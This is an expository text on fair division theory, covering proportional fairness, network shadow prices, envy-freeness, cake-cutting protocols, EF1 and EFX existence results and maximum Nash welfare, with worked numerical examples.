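The product rule looks worse when options are added. Suppose Finn and Grace can reach utilities of (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) and mixtures of these, with Finn's listed first. The rule gives them 75 each. A new technology then makes (100, 70) possible, along with its mixtures with the earlier options. Grace could now have more than before at any level of Finn's utility above zero. But the rule chooses (100, 70), which leaves her 5 points worse off, because Finn's gain of 33% outweighs her loss of 7%.

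Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived their rule by replacing independence with the requirement that an expansion of this kind never hurt the person in Grace's position. Under their rule, each person would get about 77. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that no rule can satisfy independence, this monotonicity condition and Nash's other axioms together.

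Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* defends the product without the independence axiom, replacing it with a weak principle of justice named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Under this principle, one allocation is better than another if it gives everyone at least as much and someone more, possibly after swapping people's names. So (60, 75) is better than (72, 60), because swapping the names turns it into (75, 60), which gives the first person more and the second person the same.

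If we multiply Ann's utilities by 1.2, the egalitarian allocation changes from (60, 60) to (72, 60), and the proportionally fair one changes from (50, 75) to (60, 75). The second is now better by the Suppes–Sen principle. If the choice of scale shouldn't matter, then the original (60, 60) was a bad choice too. For two people, the same reasoning rules out every allocation with a lower product than some alternative, because there is always a scale on which the alternative is better. The allocation with the highest product is never ruled out, because a better allocation on any scale would need a higher product.

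Mariotti's result suggests that scale invariance matters more than independence, since anyone who accepts scale invariance needs only a mild principle to arrive at the product. Someone who thinks that utilities have meaningful units has a good reason to reject scale invariance.

### One long flow and two short ones

In a network, each user's utility can be their data rate. Massoulié gives an example with two links, each of capacity 1. One long flow of data crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow. If the long flow has rate *r*, each short flow can have rate 1 − *r*.

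The utilitarian rule maximises *r* + 2(1 − *r*) = 2 − *r*, so it shuts the long flow out. The egalitarian rule sets all three rates equal. Proportional fairness maximises

ln *r* + 2 ln(1 − *r*),

which requires 1/*r* = 2/(1 − *r*), so *r* = 1/3.

| Rule | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportionally fair | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Egalitarian | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

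Suppose all flows start at equal rates and the long flow gives up 0.05, or 10% of its rate. That frees capacity on both links, so each short flow can gain 10%. The percentage changes sum to +10%, so equal rates are not proportionally fair. Further small shifts also have a positive sum until the long flow's rate falls to 1/3, where its percentage loss equals the short flows' combined percentage gains.

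### Why the long flow pays twice

A shadow price measures how much a little more of a scarce resource would improve the objective. Here the objective is the sum of logarithms, and the shadow price of each link is 3/2, so an extra 0.01 of capacity on one link would raise the sum by about 0.015. If the extra capacity goes to the short flow on that link, whose rate is 2/3, the sum rises at the slope of the logarithm at 2/3, which is 1/(2/3) = 3/2.

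The long flow needs capacity on both links, so each unit of its rate costs 3/2 + 3/2 = 3. A unit of a short flow's rate costs only 3/2. Multiplying rates by prices gives what each flow pays in total:

- Long flow: 1/3 × 3 = 1
- Each short flow: 2/3 × 3/2 = 1

All three flows spend the same amount, as they would in a market with equal budgets. The long flow gets half the rate because its price is twice as high. Each flow uses 2/3 of a unit of capacity, which the long flow spreads over two links. Equal rates would have given the long flow a full unit of capacity and each short flow half a unit.

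When the links differ, their prices differ too. In the earlier network with capacities of 10 and 16, the proportionally fair rates are 6 for Carla, 4 for Dev and 12 for Emma, instead of the egalitarian 5, 5 and 11. The shadow price is 1/6 on Carla's link, twice the 1/12 on Emma's less crowded link. Dev uses both links and pays the sum of the two prices, 1/4 per unit.

No central authority has to calculate these prices. In *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, Kelly describes a system where each link marks a share of the data packets passing through it, and marks a larger share as its load rises. Each user steadily increases their rate, but also reduces it in proportion to the marks they receive. A long flow collects marks on more links, so its rate settles lower. The marks act as prices, and Kelly proves that the rates converge to a proportionally fair allocation. The model uses a rising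 congestion penalty in place of a fixed capacity.

Real users arrive and leave all the time. Massoulié reports that under standard assumptions about this traffic, proportional fairness keeps the number of waiting users from growing without limit whenever the links can carry the average load. Max-min fairness does too, so performance on this measure is not a reason to choose one rule over the other.

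### Weights and willingness to pay

The weighted version of proportional fairness multiplies each person's percentage change by a positive weight *wᵢ*:

*w*₁(*y*₁ − *x*₁)/*x*₁ + … + *wₙ*(*yₙ* − *xₙ*)/*xₙ* ≤ 0.

On convex problems, this is equivalent to maximising the sum of *wᵢ* ln *xᵢ*. In a network, each user's rate is their weight divided by the total price along their route. If the long flow in the example has a weight of 2 and the short flows keep a weight of 1, the price of each link rises to 2. The long flow gets 2/4 and each short flow gets 1/2, so the long flow reaches the egalitarian rate by spending twice as much as each short flow.

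Kelly interprets the weight as the amount a user is willing to pay per unit of time. On a single link everyone faces the same price, so capacity is divided in proportion to what people pay. Kelly then assumes that each user chooses a payment to maximise their own utility minus what they spend, ignoring their effect on the price, which is reasonable when there are many users. The resulting allocation maximises total utility, net of congestion costs, even though the network has no access to users' utility functions.

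That is a strong argument for efficiency, but with freely chosen payments, weighted proportional fairness becomes a way of reaching the utilitarian optimum, with utility measured in money. It also favours the rich. Suppose two households of the same size share 8 units of water, and one pays 3 while the other pays 1. The first gets 6 units and the second gets 2, although the second may need the water just as much and have less money.

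The regulator could set the weights instead. A household of four could have four times the weight of a person living alone, so that each person counts equally. Kelly also mentions cooperative networks, where users choose weights without any payment. Kıbrıs interprets weights in bargaining as differences in bargaining power, which a regulator might well prefer not to reproduce.

Kelly shows that any allocation of positive rates is proportionally fair for some set of weights. A company that calls its allocation "weighted proportionally fair" therefore tells readers very little unless it also explains where the weights came from.

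### Cheap use and large relative gains

Without weights, proportional fairness favors people who need little of what is scarce. Le Boudec's example has four links in a row, with one short flow on each and one long flow across all of them. The long flow gets 1/5 of each link's capacity and each short flow gets 4/5, while max-min fairness would give every flow 1/2. With 99 links, the long flow would get 1%. This still meets the guarantee of 1/*n* of its maximum, but that guarantee is weak with 100 flows.

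Whether this is fair depends on why serving the person takes more resources. If a company sends data across a continent when it could store a copy nearby, it seems reasonable for the company to get a slower connection. But if the long flow belongs to a remote village, the villagers get a slow connection because of where they live. An egalitarian would want the other users to make up for at least some of that disadvantage, which the unweighted rule doesn't require.

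The rule also rewards large relative gains, which usually favours people who have little. Moving from (1, 100) to (2, 50) leaves the product unchanged, so a gain of 1 point for the worse-off person offsets a loss of 50 for the other. Kelly describes the criterion as favouring small flows, but less emphatically than max-min fairness. In the earlier example of three people with utilities of 1, 100 and 100, leximin prefers (2, 3, 3), but proportional fairness rejects the change because the product falls from 10,000 to 18.

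## Theory: envy-freeness and the comparison of bundles

Under the egalitarian rule and proportional fairness, all that counts is the utility people get from their own bundles. Envy-freeness also depends on how much they would value everyone else's. If *uᵢ*(*Aⱼ*) is the value that participant *i* places on *j*'s bundle, an allocation is envy-free when

*uᵢ*(*Aᵢ*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*Aⱼ*) for every *i* and *j*.

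For ten people this means 90 comparisons, and each person can make their own nine without knowing anyone else's utilities.

George Gamow and Marvin Stern raised the problem in a 1958 puzzle book, where three people share brandy and disagree about which glass holds the most. Duncan Foley brought the idea into economics in 1967. With several divisible goods, envy-freeness is easy to achieve on its own, because the regulator can give everyone an equal part of each good. But an equal split is usually wasteful, as it was for Ann and Ben, so economists such as Hal Varian (1974) looked for envy-free allocations that are also Pareto optimal.

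### One person's values at a time

Both sides of the inequality use the same person's utility function, so doubling Ben's utilities doubles both sides and doesn't change whether he envies anyone. *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* (Hosseini, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with equitability, which requires everyone to get the same utility. Rescaling one person's utilities can make an equitable allocation inequitable.

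The zero point doesn't matter either. If Ann has 60 points from some other source, she keeps them whichever bundle she holds. The regulator only needs to know how each person ranks the bundles.

Envy-freeness relies only on separate individual rankings, but it avoids the conclusion of Arrow's theorem, that one person's preferences always prevail, because it violates one of the theorem's conditions. That condition requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. To find out whether Ann envies Ben, we have to ask how she would rank another allocation, in which they have swapped bundles.

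Envy-freeness also does not depend on whether people think others got too little. In an example from *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Gasarch, 2026), Alice values her own piece of a cake at 7/18, Bob's at 1/18 and Carol's at 10/18. She envies Carol, which violates envy-freeness. She also thinks Bob got a terrible deal, but this is not a violation, because only Bob's opinion of his own piece matters.

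The word "envy" is a little misleading, because in the technical sense it means preferring someone else's bundle to your own. A woman who is delighted that her brother inherited the piano still envies him if she would have liked it more than her own share. Resenting a colleague's good fortune doesn't count as envy if you would not swap with him. In the standard model, people care only about their own bundle, so envy as a feeling is excluded. It is therefore wrong to dismiss the test as a concession to spite, but a regulator also can't promise that an envy-free allocation will leave nobody resentful.

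### The envy-free range for Ann and Ben

On the main stretch of the efficient frontier, Ann has all of Y and a share *t* of X, and Ben has the rest of X. Ann does not envy Ben if

40 + 60*t* ≥ 60(1 − *t*), which gives *t* ≥ 1/6.

Ben does not envy Ann if

90(1 − *t*) ≥ 90*t* + 10, which gives *t* ≤ 4/9.

| Ann's share of X | Ann's value for her own bundle | Ann's value for Ben's | Ben's value for his own bundle | Ben's value for Ann's | Who envies? |
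|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 10 | Ann |
| 1/6 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 | Nobody |
| 1/3 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | Nobody |
| 4/9 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50 | 50 | Nobody |
| 7/12 | 75 | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 | Ben |

The allocation is envy-free for every value of *t* from 1/6 to 4/9. The proportionally fair allocation is at one end of this range and the egalitarian one is inside it. The last row shows the allocation that the egalitarian rule chose after Ben's numbers doubled, in which Ben envies Ann.

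Many allocations can therefore be envy-free, and the criterion does not rank them. Within the range, Ben's utility can be anything from 50 to 75, so the regulator still has a lot to decide. The wasteful equal split, which gives each of them half of both goods, is also envy-free.

### A market with equal budgets

One way to find an allocation that is both envy-free and Pareto optimal is to give everyone the same budget and let them buy what they like at common prices. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a budget of 1 in tokens that are worthless outside the market, so both spend everything. If they buy all of X and Y, the two prices must add up to 2.

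Suppose each good starts at a price of 1. Ben values X at 90 and Y at 10, and Ann values them at 60 and 40, so both spend their whole budgets on X. They want two units of X when there is only one, and nobody wants Y, so the price of X has to rise and the price of Y has to fall.

Ann values X 1.5 times as much as Y, so she spends her whole budget on X whenever it costs less than 1.5 times as much as Y. If the price ratio were above 1.5, she would spend her whole budget on Y and Ben would spend his on X. Spending on each good would then be 1, so the prices would be equal, which contradicts a ratio above 1.5. The ratio must therefore be exactly 1.5. Since the prices add up to 2, X costs 1.2 and Y costs 0.8.

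At these prices, Ben gets 75 points per token from X and 12.5 from Y, so he buys 1/1.2 = 5/6 of X. Ann gets 50 points per token from either good, so she is willing to buy all of Y for 0.8 and spend the other 0.2 on a sixth of X. Together they buy exactly what is available, so this is a competitive equilibrium, with *t* = 1/6.

Nobody envies anybody, because everyone could have bought anyone else's bundle and chose their own. Ann could have bought Ben's five sixths of X for 1 token, and Ben could have bought what Ann has. This argument works for any number of people, even if their utilities are not additive, as long as everyone has the same budget, faces the same prices and buys the bundle they like best.

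The equilibrium is also Pareto optimal. Suppose another allocation made Ann better off and Ben no worse off. Ann's new bundle would cost more than 1, because otherwise she would have bought it. Ben's would cost at least 1, because if it cost less, he could have done better by buying it and spending the rest of his budget on more of X. The two bundles would then cost more than 2 in total, but all the goods together cost exactly 2.

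The equilibrium is the proportionally fair allocation from the previous section. Lin, Wu and Zhou (2025) note in *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* that maximising the product of utilities always produces such an equilibrium when goods are divisible.

### Unequal entitlements and real money

Equal budgets make sense when people have equal claims, but claims are often unequal. Suppose Ben paid two thirds of the cost of X and Y. He could then have a budget of 4/3 and Ann a budget of 2/3. The prices become 4/3 for X and 2/3 for Y, so Ben buys all of X and Ann buys all of Y.

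Ann would still prefer Ben's bundle, by 60 to 40, so the allocation fails the ordinary test. A weighted version of the test divides the value of each bundle by its holder's entitlement. For Ann, her own bundle scores 40/(1/3) = 120 and Ben's scores 60/(2/3) = 90, so by this test she does not envy Ben. But the regulator has to defend the entitlements. Two telephone companies might each claim the larger share of new spectrum, one because it has more customers and the other because it has less spectrum already.

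When people spend real money, the usual test is envy-free pricing. The seller posts prices, and each buyer must get a bundle that they like best after subtracting its price. In the earlier example of three people who want the same water, the price settles at 6 per unit and one person buys it all. This counts as envy-free because the other two would rather have no water than pay that price. A tariff that rises with the amount bought can also be envy-free if there is enough water to meet demand, because everyone chooses from the same schedule.

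Envy-free pricing therefore protects buyers from favouritism, but it doesn't help people who can't afford the price. A regulator worried about access to water will need another standard.

### Why additivity matters for proportionality

Hsu proved that an envy-free allocation of all the goods is also proportional if utilities are additive. The proof adds up one person's values for all the bundles to get their value for all the goods.

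That step fails without additivity, as in the earlier network with one long flow and two short ones. A flow's bundle is its capacity on the two links. Both links together are worth a rate of 1 to the long flow, but either link alone is worth nothing to it.

Now suppose each short flow gets the whole of its link and the long flow gets nothing. The long flow would still have a rate of zero if it swapped with either short flow, because it would have capacity on only one link. Neither short flow would gain from a swap. The allocation is therefore envy-free, even though one user has a rate of zero.

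More generally, if the long flow has rate *r*, each short flow has rate 1 − *r*. A short flow envies the long one only when *r* is more than 1/2, and the long flow never envies a short one. Envy-freeness therefore protects the short flows but not the long one. If the long flow belongs to a remote village, the regulator could disconnect it without violating envy-freeness.

One remedy is to compare each person's bundle with the average bundle of any group of other people. The average of the two short flows' bundles has a capacity of (1 − *r*)/2 on each link, which the long flow could use. The long flow therefore passes the test if *r* ≥ (1 − *r*)/2, or *r* ≥ 1/3. This stricter test allows the long flow any rate from 1/3, the proportionally fair rate, to 1/2, the egalitarian rate.

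### Removing envy by destroying goods

A regulator can also eliminate envy by making people worse off. *The Mathematics of Impossible Fairness* (University of Illinois, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who share three paintings that they value equally. If Alice gets two, Bob envies her. Burning one of hers removes the envy, but it leaves Alice worse off and Bob no better off. Similarly, a regulator could withhold a radio licence just to keep two operators equal.

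Envy-freeness needs a second condition that excludes this before it is a sensible goal. Theorists usually require the allocation to be complete, meaning that every good goes to someone, as *The Cost of EFX* (Lim, Neoh and Teh, 2026) does. Requiring Pareto optimality also excludes it.

### Dividing a cake by asking questions

Calculating equilibrium prices requires knowing how much each person values everything. Cake-cutting protocols need less information. Each person only has to value particular pieces, or mark where they would cut to get a piece of a given value. For two people, cut-and-choose produces an envy-free division. John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a method for three in the early 1960s.

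Suppose Hana, Ivo and Jill share a cake. Hana cuts it into three pieces that she values equally. Ivo trims his favourite piece until it is only as good as his second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside. Jill then takes the piece she likes best. Ivo chooses next, and must take the trimmed piece if Jill has left it, so Hana gets the last piece, which is untrimmed. Jill does not envy anyone because she chose first. Ivo does not envy anyone because at least one of his two equal favourites was left for him. Hana does not envy anyone because she thinks no piece is better than an untrimmed one.

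They still have to divide the trimmings. If Jill took the trimmed piece, Ivo cuts the trimmings into three parts that he values equally. Jill chooses first, then Hana, and Ivo takes the last part. Hana does not envy Jill, because even with all the trimmings Jill would only have one of Hana's original thirds. If Ivo took the trimmed piece instead, he and Jill swap roles. The whole procedure takes at most five cuts.

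Larger groups were much harder. According to Gasarch, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published a method for any number of people in 1995, but the number of cuts had no upper limit. Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found a limit in 2016, but it was a tower of six exponents, far too large to be useful.

*Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) solved the problem up to a constant factor in late 2026. It proves that the number of questions the best deterministic protocol needs grows as the cube of the number of people. The lower bound holds even when everyone's tastes are almost uniform. Gasarch reports that eleven researchers contributed to this result, using the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra.

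Proportionality requires far fewer questions, since the number grows only as *n* log *n*. For 100 people, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 700 questions instead of a million. A regulator who has to ask people for their values one question at a time might reasonably settle for proportionality.

### One house and two people

None of these methods works when the goods are indivisible. If a divorcing couple both want the house, for example, even the equal-budget market fails, because both would buy it at any price up to 1 and neither can afford it at a higher price.

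Feige and Gafni (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Optional Selling*, discuss the obvious solution of selling the house and splitting the money equally. This is always envy-free, but it can be very wasteful if the couple values the house far above its market price. Suppose one partner values it at 600,000 and the other at 400,000, but it would sell for only 300,000. After a sale, each has 150,000.

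They would both do better if the partner who values the house more kept it and paid the other a sum *p*. The one who keeps it has no envy if 600,000 − *p* ≥ *p*, so *p* can be at most 300,000. The other has no envy if *p* ≥ 400,000 − *p*, so *p* must be at least 200,000. Any payment in that range is envy-free, but the partner who keeps the house has to be able to raise the money. Housemates can divide rent on the same principle.

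### Envy up to one good, or up to any good

Often neither a sale nor a payment is possible. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) gives the examples of time slots at a pottery studio and athletes in a sports draft. In such cases, one can relax the test to permit limited envy.

An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if, whenever one person envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. Plaut and Roughgarden describe this removal as a thought experiment.

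With additive utilities, taking turns picking goods achieves EF1. Suppose Ann picks first, then Ben, and they keep alternating. Ben may envy Ann because of her first pick. But if we ignore that pick, Ben chooses before Ann in each round, so he likes each of his goods at least as much as the one she takes next.

Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues credit a more general method to Richard Lipton and co-authors. It gives out the goods one at a time, always to someone whom nobody envies. If everyone is envied by somebody, some people must form a ring in which each envies the next. Each of them takes the next person's bundle, which makes them all better off, and these swaps are repeated until nobody envies at least one person. Any envy of a bundle then disappears if we take away the last good added to it. The method works whenever extra goods never make a bundle worse.

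EF1 can allow large inequalities, because the good we ignore may be the most valuable one. Suppose two people both value a house at 100, a car at 10 and a piano at 10. If one gets the house and the car and the other gets only the piano, the allocation is EF1, since without the house the bundles would be worth the same. It seems much fairer to give the second person the car as well.

Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) requires that removing any single good from an envied bundle, even the least valuable one, eliminates the envy. Suppose one person gets a house and a car, and another gets a piano. If we remove the car, the second person still prefers the house to the piano, so the allocation is not EFX. If the first person gets only the house, removing it leaves nothing to envy.

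If the only thing to share is one house, the allocation is EF1 and EFX whoever gets it. Neither notion therefore helps the regulator choose between the two people or requires compensation for the loser.

### When EFX allocations exist

EF1 allocations always exist if extra goods do no harm. It is much harder to determine whether EFX allocations always exist. Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors introduced EFX in 2016 and could not settle the question, but by the end of November 2026 researchers had answered it for many cases. In the table, "any utilities" means any utilities for which extra goods do no harm.

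| Case | Does an EFX allocation always exist? |
|---|---|
| Two people, any utilities | Yes |
| Three people, at least one with additive utilities | Yes |
| Three people, any utilities, at most seven goods | Yes |
| Three people, any utilities, eight or more goods | No |
| Four or more people, additive utilities | Open |

A version of cut-and-choose is enough to find an EFX allocation for two people. One person divides the goods into two bundles, either of which she would accept under EFX, and the other takes the bundle he prefers.

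*EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three people, here called Ada, Bea and Cal. The eight goods are two each of types A, B and C, one x and one y. At first, each person values a bundle by the best pair of goods in it. Ada's favourite pair is A with y, worth 6, followed by B with C, worth 5, and A with x, worth 4. Bea and Cal have the same preferences, with B and C respectively in the role of A.

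With these values, there is only one EFX allocation, apart from swapping the names and letters. Ada gets A and y, Bea gets B, both Cs and x, and Cal gets A and B. The example then changes Ada's value for any bundle that contains B, C and x to 7, and changes Bea's and Cal's preferences correspondingly. If we remove one C from Bea's bundle, it still contains those three goods, and Ada prefers them to her own bundle. The allocation is therefore no longer EFX, and the paper proves that the change does not create a new EFX allocation.

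Akrami and colleagues show that EFX can also fail under preferences that look less contrived, where goods simply overlap. Mobile licences might overlap if a bundle's value depends on the towns it covers and covering a town twice adds nothing. So a regulator can't assume that an EFX allocation exists just because people's preferences are fairly ordinary.

It is still unknown whether an EFX allocation always exists for four or more people with additive utilities, the case that most of the theory assumes. Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* lists this as an unsolved problem and asks for a counterexample. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri et al., 2026) lists several special cases in which an EFX allocation does exist, including four people with up to nine goods, and any number of people whose utilities are of at most three types.

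Some evidence suggests that the general answer may be no. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) studies tasks that people would rather avoid, such as night shifts, and shows that EFX can fail for any number of people from four up, even with additive costs. But goods and chores often behave differently, so this result does not settle the question for goods.

A regulator who wants something close to EFX can accept an approximation or leave a good unallocated. Akrami and colleagues report that with additive utilities, there is always an allocation in which each person values their own bundle at least 61.8% as much as anyone else's bundle with any one good removed. With three people, there is always an exact EFX allocation that leaves out at most one good. This is a much milder version of burning the painting, and the regulator could sell the spare good or give it to charity.

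## Theory: when the notions agree, when they conflict and what they cost

Proportional fairness and the egalitarian rule both end Ann's envy of Ben, and both reduce total utility.

| Rule | Ann's share of X (*t*) | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Minimum | Product | Who envies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 40 | 90 | 130 | 40 | 3,600 | Ann |
| Proportionally fair | 1/6 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 50 | 3,750 | Nobody |
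| Egalitarian | 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 3,600 | Nobody |

With more people, or with indivisible goods, the notions agree less often.

### The proportionally fair allocation as a market outcome

The market with equal budgets gave Ann and Ben the proportionally fair allocation. This was no coincidence. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale wrote such a market as an optimisation problem, which divides the goods so as to maximise

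*B*₁ ln *u*₁ + … + *Bₙ* ln *uₙ*,

where *Bᵢ* is person *i*'s budget. As *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) notes, the solutions are exactly the allocations that maximise Nash welfare weighted by budgets. If every budget is 1, this is the sum of logarithms that proportional fairness maximises.

The shadow prices of the goods are the market prices. If person *i* values the whole of good *j* at *vᵢⱼ*, giving them a little more of it raises the sum of logarithms at the rate *vᵢⱼ*/*uᵢ*. At the optimum, only people with the highest rate for a good hold any of it, and that rate is its price. In the proportionally fair allocation, Ann has 50 points, so her rates are 60/50 = 1.2 for X and 40/50 = 0.8 for Y. Ben has 75 points, so his are 90/75 = 1.2 for X and 10/75 = 0.13 for Y. The highest rates are 1.2 for X and 0.8 for Y, the same as the market prices.

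Adding up *vᵢⱼ*/*uᵢ* over the goods that person *i* holds gives *uᵢ*/*uᵢ*, so everyone's bundle costs exactly 1. As in the market, everyone spends the same amount on the goods that give them the most value for money, so nobody envies anyone else.

*Matching Markets* (2021) states the equivalence in both directions and that the equilibrium prices and utilities are unique. Uniqueness is useful to a regulator because nobody can object that a different equilibrium would have been better for them.

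The equivalence extends beyond additive utilities. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) works with the broader class of concave, homogeneous utilities. Homogeneous means that doubling everything in a bundle multiplies its utility by the same factor, whatever the bundle. Data rates in a network qualify, because twice the capacity on every link allows twice the rate.

This condition fails when utility includes a fixed amount from elsewhere. When the regulator counted Ann's 60 outside points, proportional fairness gave her none of X, so she would envy Ben by 60 to 40. Whether the proportionally fair allocation is envy-free can therefore depend on the choice of zero point.

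### Envy under the egalitarian rule

With two people, additive utilities and divisible goods, the normalised egalitarian rule gives each person at least half of the value they place on all the goods, so neither envies the other. This reasoning fails with three people. Suppose Kim, Leo and Mia share two divisible goods.

| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | 100 | 0 |
| Leo | 75 | 25 |
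| Mia | 50 | 50 |

Under proportional fairness, Kim and Leo each get half of X and Mia gets Y. Their utilities are 50, 37.5 and 50 points, and nobody envies anybody. But Leo is the worst off, so the egalitarian rule moves goods to him until all three have 44.4 points. Kim then gets 4/9 of X, Leo gets 5/9 of X and 1/9 of Y, and Mia gets 8/9 of Y.

Leo now has more of both goods than Kim, who envies him. An egalitarian would say that Leo needs the larger bundle to be as well off as Kim. Someone who cares about envy would say that Kim has just as good a claim to X, and that Leo's lower value for it is no reason to give him more. Proportionality doesn't decide between these views, because Kim still has more than a third of her total value.

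### Maximum Nash welfare and indivisible goods

When goods are indivisible, maximising the product of utilities still limits envy. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) proved that with additive utilities, every allocation with the highest product is EF1. It is also Pareto optimal, since any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the product. Letting people take turns picking goods also achieves EF1, but it can leave open trades that would benefit everyone.

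The core of the proof is short. Suppose Nina envies Oscar, and let *N* and *O* be their utilities from their own bundles. Take any good in Oscar's bundle, worth *a* to Nina and *b* to Oscar. Since the product is already at its maximum, giving that good to Nina can't raise it:

(*N* + *a*)(*O* − *b*) ≤ *N* × *O*, which rearranges to *a*/(*N* + *a*) ≤ *b*/*O*.

Lin and colleagues derive stronger guarantees for special cases from the same inequality. To get EF1, we add it up over all the goods in Oscar's bundle. The right-hand sides sum to 1, because Oscar's values for his goods add up to *O*. On the left, let *a*\* be Nina's value for the good she likes best in his bundle. Replacing *N* + *a* with *N* + *a*\* in every denominator can only make the terms smaller, so

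(Nina's value for Oscar's bundle)/(*N* + *a*\*) ≤ 1.

Nina therefore values Oscar's bundle at no more than *N* + *a*\*. If we remove the good worth *a*\* to her from his bundle, she no longer envies him.

The proof assumes that everyone can get something of value. If there are more people than goods, the product of utilities is zero in every allocation. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard remedy, which is to give something of value to as many people as possible and then maximise the product of those people's utilities.

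The rule often does better than EF1 requires. In the earlier example, two people both value a house at 100, a car at 10 and a piano at 10. EF1 allows one of them to have the house and the car, but the product of their values is then 110 × 10 = 1,100. Giving the car and the piano to the person without the house raises the product to 100 × 20 = 2,000.

Maximizing the product of utilities does not guarantee EFX. In an example from Lim and colleagues, three people share four goods, and the only allocation with the highest product gives them utilities of 6, 5 and 1. The third person values one of the first person's two goods at 2, so would still envy the first person if the other good were removed. Lin and colleagues report that the rule doesn't guarantee any fixed fraction of EFX in general.

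The notions agree more when preferences are simple. Lin and colleagues note that if every good is worth either 1 or 0 to each person, leximin and maximum Nash welfare are equivalent and, with careful tie-breaking, give an EFX allocation. A regulator who only asks people which items they would accept can therefore avoid much of the dispute over which objective to use.

The proof adds up values good by good, so it fails when goods are worth more together. Suppose two telephone companies want four identical blocks of spectrum. Each block is worth 1 to the first company. The second needs three blocks for a working network, so three are worth 10 to it, while one or two are worth only 1. The product of their values is highest when the second company gets three blocks and the first gets one. The first company would still envy the second if we removed one of the second's blocks, so the allocation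 is not EF1.

### Why only the product limits envy

Suppose Petra and Quinn share 100 identical indivisible goods, each worth 1 to Petra and 3 to Quinn.

| Rule | Petra's goods | Quinn's goods | Petra's utility | Quinn's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Egalitarian | 75 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 150 |

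Under the egalitarian rule Quinn envies Petra, and we would have to remove 50 of Petra's goods to end the envy. With 1,000 goods we would have to remove 500. So even a regulator who tolerates envy up to a hundred goods can't rely on the egalitarian rule.

In October 2026 Karen Frilya Celine, Warut Suksompong and Nicholas Teh proved a general result of this kind in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*. Among rules that maximise some function of the participants' utilities, only maximum Nash welfare guarantees that removing at most *k* goods from an envied bundle ends the envy, for any fixed number *k*, however large. It is also the only such rule that meets a weaker guarantee, that each of *n* people would reach 1/*n* of the value they place on all the goods if they received at most *k* more.

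The theorem has several conditions:

- Utilities are additive.
- The function is continuous when all utilities are positive, and it rises whenever any one person's utility rises.
- The guarantee has to hold whatever values people have, except where no allocation gives everyone something of value.

The plain egalitarian rule does not meet the second condition, because raising a better-off person's utility leaves the minimum unchanged. But the example of Petra and Quinn shows directly that the rule fails EF1. Sheung Man Yuen and Suksompong had already proved in 2023 that only maximum Nash welfare guarantees EF1. The newer theorem shows that no other rule comes close to doing so.

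The proof uses only identical goods. For any positive utilities *x*₁ and *x*₂, suppose two people share 2*L* goods, each worth *x*₁/*L* to the first person and *x*₂/*L* to the second. An equal split then gives them *x*₁ and *x*₂. The guarantee keeps the rule within *k* goods of an equal split, and *k* goods become a negligible share as *L* grows. For large *L*, the rule therefore can't give the first person 1% more goods and the second 1% fewer, although that split is available. Its function therefore can't rank (1.01*x*₁, 0.99*x*₂) above (*x*₁, *x*₂).

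The same is true for a change of any size, even a thousandth of a percent. A long chain of tiny changes, each raising one utility and lowering the other by the same percentage, connects any two pairs of utilities with the same product. The function never rises along this chain in either direction, so it has the same value at both ends and must depend only on the product.

How much this supports maximum Nash welfare depends on what the utilities mean. With identical goods, limiting envy to *k* goods means splitting them almost equally, however much each person gains from one. That is very close to assuming scale invariance, which is hard to defend when utilities have real units. If a good is a dose of painkiller that gives Petra one day without pain and Quinn three, an egalitarian may be happy to give Petra 75 of 100 doses, so that each has 75 days without pain. The theorem is no reason for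 this egalitarian to reconsider. But a regulator who has already decided to limit envy can conclude from it that there is only one function of utilities to maximise.

Rules that fall outside the theorem's conditions can also guarantee EF1. Taking turns does so, but it does not maximise a function of utilities. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* describes another rule, which guarantees EF1 when every value is a whole number. It counts a utility of 3 as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, a utility of 4 as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, and so on, then maximises the total. This rule can produce a higher sum of utilities than maximum Nash welfare, and it might suit a system in which people distribute whole points among the items.

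### What normalisation changes

Much of the conflict between Petra and Quinn comes from their different scales. If we divide each person's values by their value for all 100 goods, every good is worth 1/100 to both. The egalitarian rule then gives each of them 50 goods.

Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, worked out how far this helps. They study rules that maximise a generalised mean of the normalised utilities,

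((*u*₁*ᵖ* + … + *uₙᵖ*)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

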